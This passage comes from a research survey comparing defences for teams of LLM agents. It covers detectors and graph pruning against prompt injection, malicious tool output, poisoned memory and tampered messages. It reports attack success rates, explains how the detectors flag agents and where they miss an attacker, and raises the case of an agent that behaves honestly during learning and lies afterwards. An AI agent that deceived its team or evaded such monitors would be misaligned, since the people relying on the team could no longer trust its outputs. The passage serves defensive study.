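2. A graph neural network passes these numbers along the links to estimate how the message would change every agent's state and the state of the whole team. No language model runs at this stage.
3. A second network, trained only on honest runs, tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It does this well for familiar states and badly for unusual ones.
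4. If the reconstruction error for the team or for any agent exceeds a threshold, the program blocks or replaces a message from outside, or asks an honest sender to rewrite one that an attacker altered on the way.

The detector's threshold is the median of the errors in honest runs plus three times a measure of their normal spread, so setting it doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are. All links stay in place.

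Shi and colleagues compared the four defences on teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents with three attacks each. The table gives the average attack success rate over four kinds of attack: misleading instructions, malicious tool output, poisoned memory and messages altered in transit. The random-graph figures for G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard are calculated from the published overall averages.

| Graph | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
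|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 35.6% | 15.4% | 18.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |
| Tree | 33.4% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 5.2% |
| Star | 36.2% | 17.1% | 21.0% | 17.1% | 4.6% |
| Random | 33.3% | 18.3% | 22.4% | 15.5% | 6.6% |

Accuracy under attack averaged 89.8% with SAIGuard, 80.1% with XG-Guard and 63.8% without a defence.

Most of SAIGuard's lead comes from poisoned memories, where attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against SAIGuard and 39.0% against XG-Guard. On misleading instructions the two were almost level, at 8.5% and 9.1%, and G-Safeguard did better than SAIGuard on the star graph. SAIGuard probably leads because it inspects an agent's inputs and can replace a malicious prompt with a harmless one, while the other three defences judge an agent by its outputs. In a real system, this advantage would exist only where the attack arrives through a channel that SAIGuard watches. If an attacker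 has changed the agent's model, there is no malicious input to intercept, and SAIGuard would have to recognise false statements in the agent's messages.

SAIGuard raised few false alarms on the poisoned-memory test. Of the messages it flagged, 98.4% were harmful, and it caught 99.0% of all harmful messages. A false alarm also does less harm than in the other methods, because the team loses one message or waits for a new version. But Shi and colleagues define accuracy as performance under attack, so their figures don't measure how much the checks hurt a team whose agents are all honest.

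### What the detectors cost

The detectors use small text models and neural networks that an operator can run locally, so they add few or no language-model tokens. Miao and colleagues measured time instead of tokens, and found that three rounds took 0.53 minutes on average without BlindGuard and 0.56 with it. SAIGuard would add output tokens whenever it has an agent rewrite a message, but Shi and colleagues do not count them.

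Cutting an attacker's links can also save tokens. In a full debate among eight agents, each round has 56 links. Cutting three agents' outgoing links removes 21 of them, and cutting their incoming links as well brings the total to 36, or 64%, which is more than AgentPrune's usual 30% to 50%. BlindGuard's text describes cutting in both directions, but its printed formula removes only the outgoing links, so it is unclear which saving would apply. The first round never saves tokens, and the agents whose links are cut still write unless the program stops them.

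| | AgentPrune | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard and XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it decides | Once, after a learning phase | After each round | After each round | Before a message takes effect |
| What it learns from | Questions with known answers | Dialogues with labelled attackers | Honest dialogues | Honest dialogues |
| What it removes | The lowest-scoring links | Links out of flagged agents | Links of the three most unusual agents | Suspicious messages |
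| If it makes a mistake about an honest agent | The team loses a useful link on every later question | The agent is silent for at least the next round | The agent is silent and an attacker may keep talking | The team loses or repeats one message |
| If it never flags the attacker | The attacker keeps whatever links survived | The attacker keeps all its links | The attacker keeps its links and an honest agent loses some | The lie goes through |

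A detector examines every agent again in each round, so unlike a fixed mask, it can still catch an agent that turns hostile late. If no detector notices an attacker, the remaining protection comes from the graph's structure and from how many honest agents each reader can compare the attacker with.

### Using both kinds of pruning

None of the four defence papers includes a token-saving method among its baselines. *G-Safeguard* mentions AgentPrune only as a way to save tokens, although Guibin Zhang was a lead author of both papers. The published results therefore don't show whether a learned mask or a detector protects better against the same attacker. Comparing figures across papers would be misleading, because the AgentPrune test had one liar among five agents and measured the team's accuracy, while the defence tests had three attackers among eight agents and counted individual agents' errors.

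An operator could prune the graph to save tokens and then run a detector on what remains. If pruning happened to cut the attacker's links, fewer agents would read its first-round lie. But pruning could also weaken the detector. When Miao and colleagues removed information about neighbours and the whole team from BlindGuard, detection became much worse, and they attribute its weaker results on random graphs to sparse, irregular links. G-Safeguard may work better on pruned graphs, since its training graphs ranged from sparse to complete.

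A missed attacker would also do more harm on the pruned graph if the mask had favoured its links, as in the earlier example of an agent that was honest only during learning.

A direct test would need four versions of one team: the full graph and the pruned graph, each with and without a detector. In all four, the same agent would start lying after the learning phase. Measuring clean accuracy, attack damage, and tokens used from the first round onward would cover all three parts of the objective.
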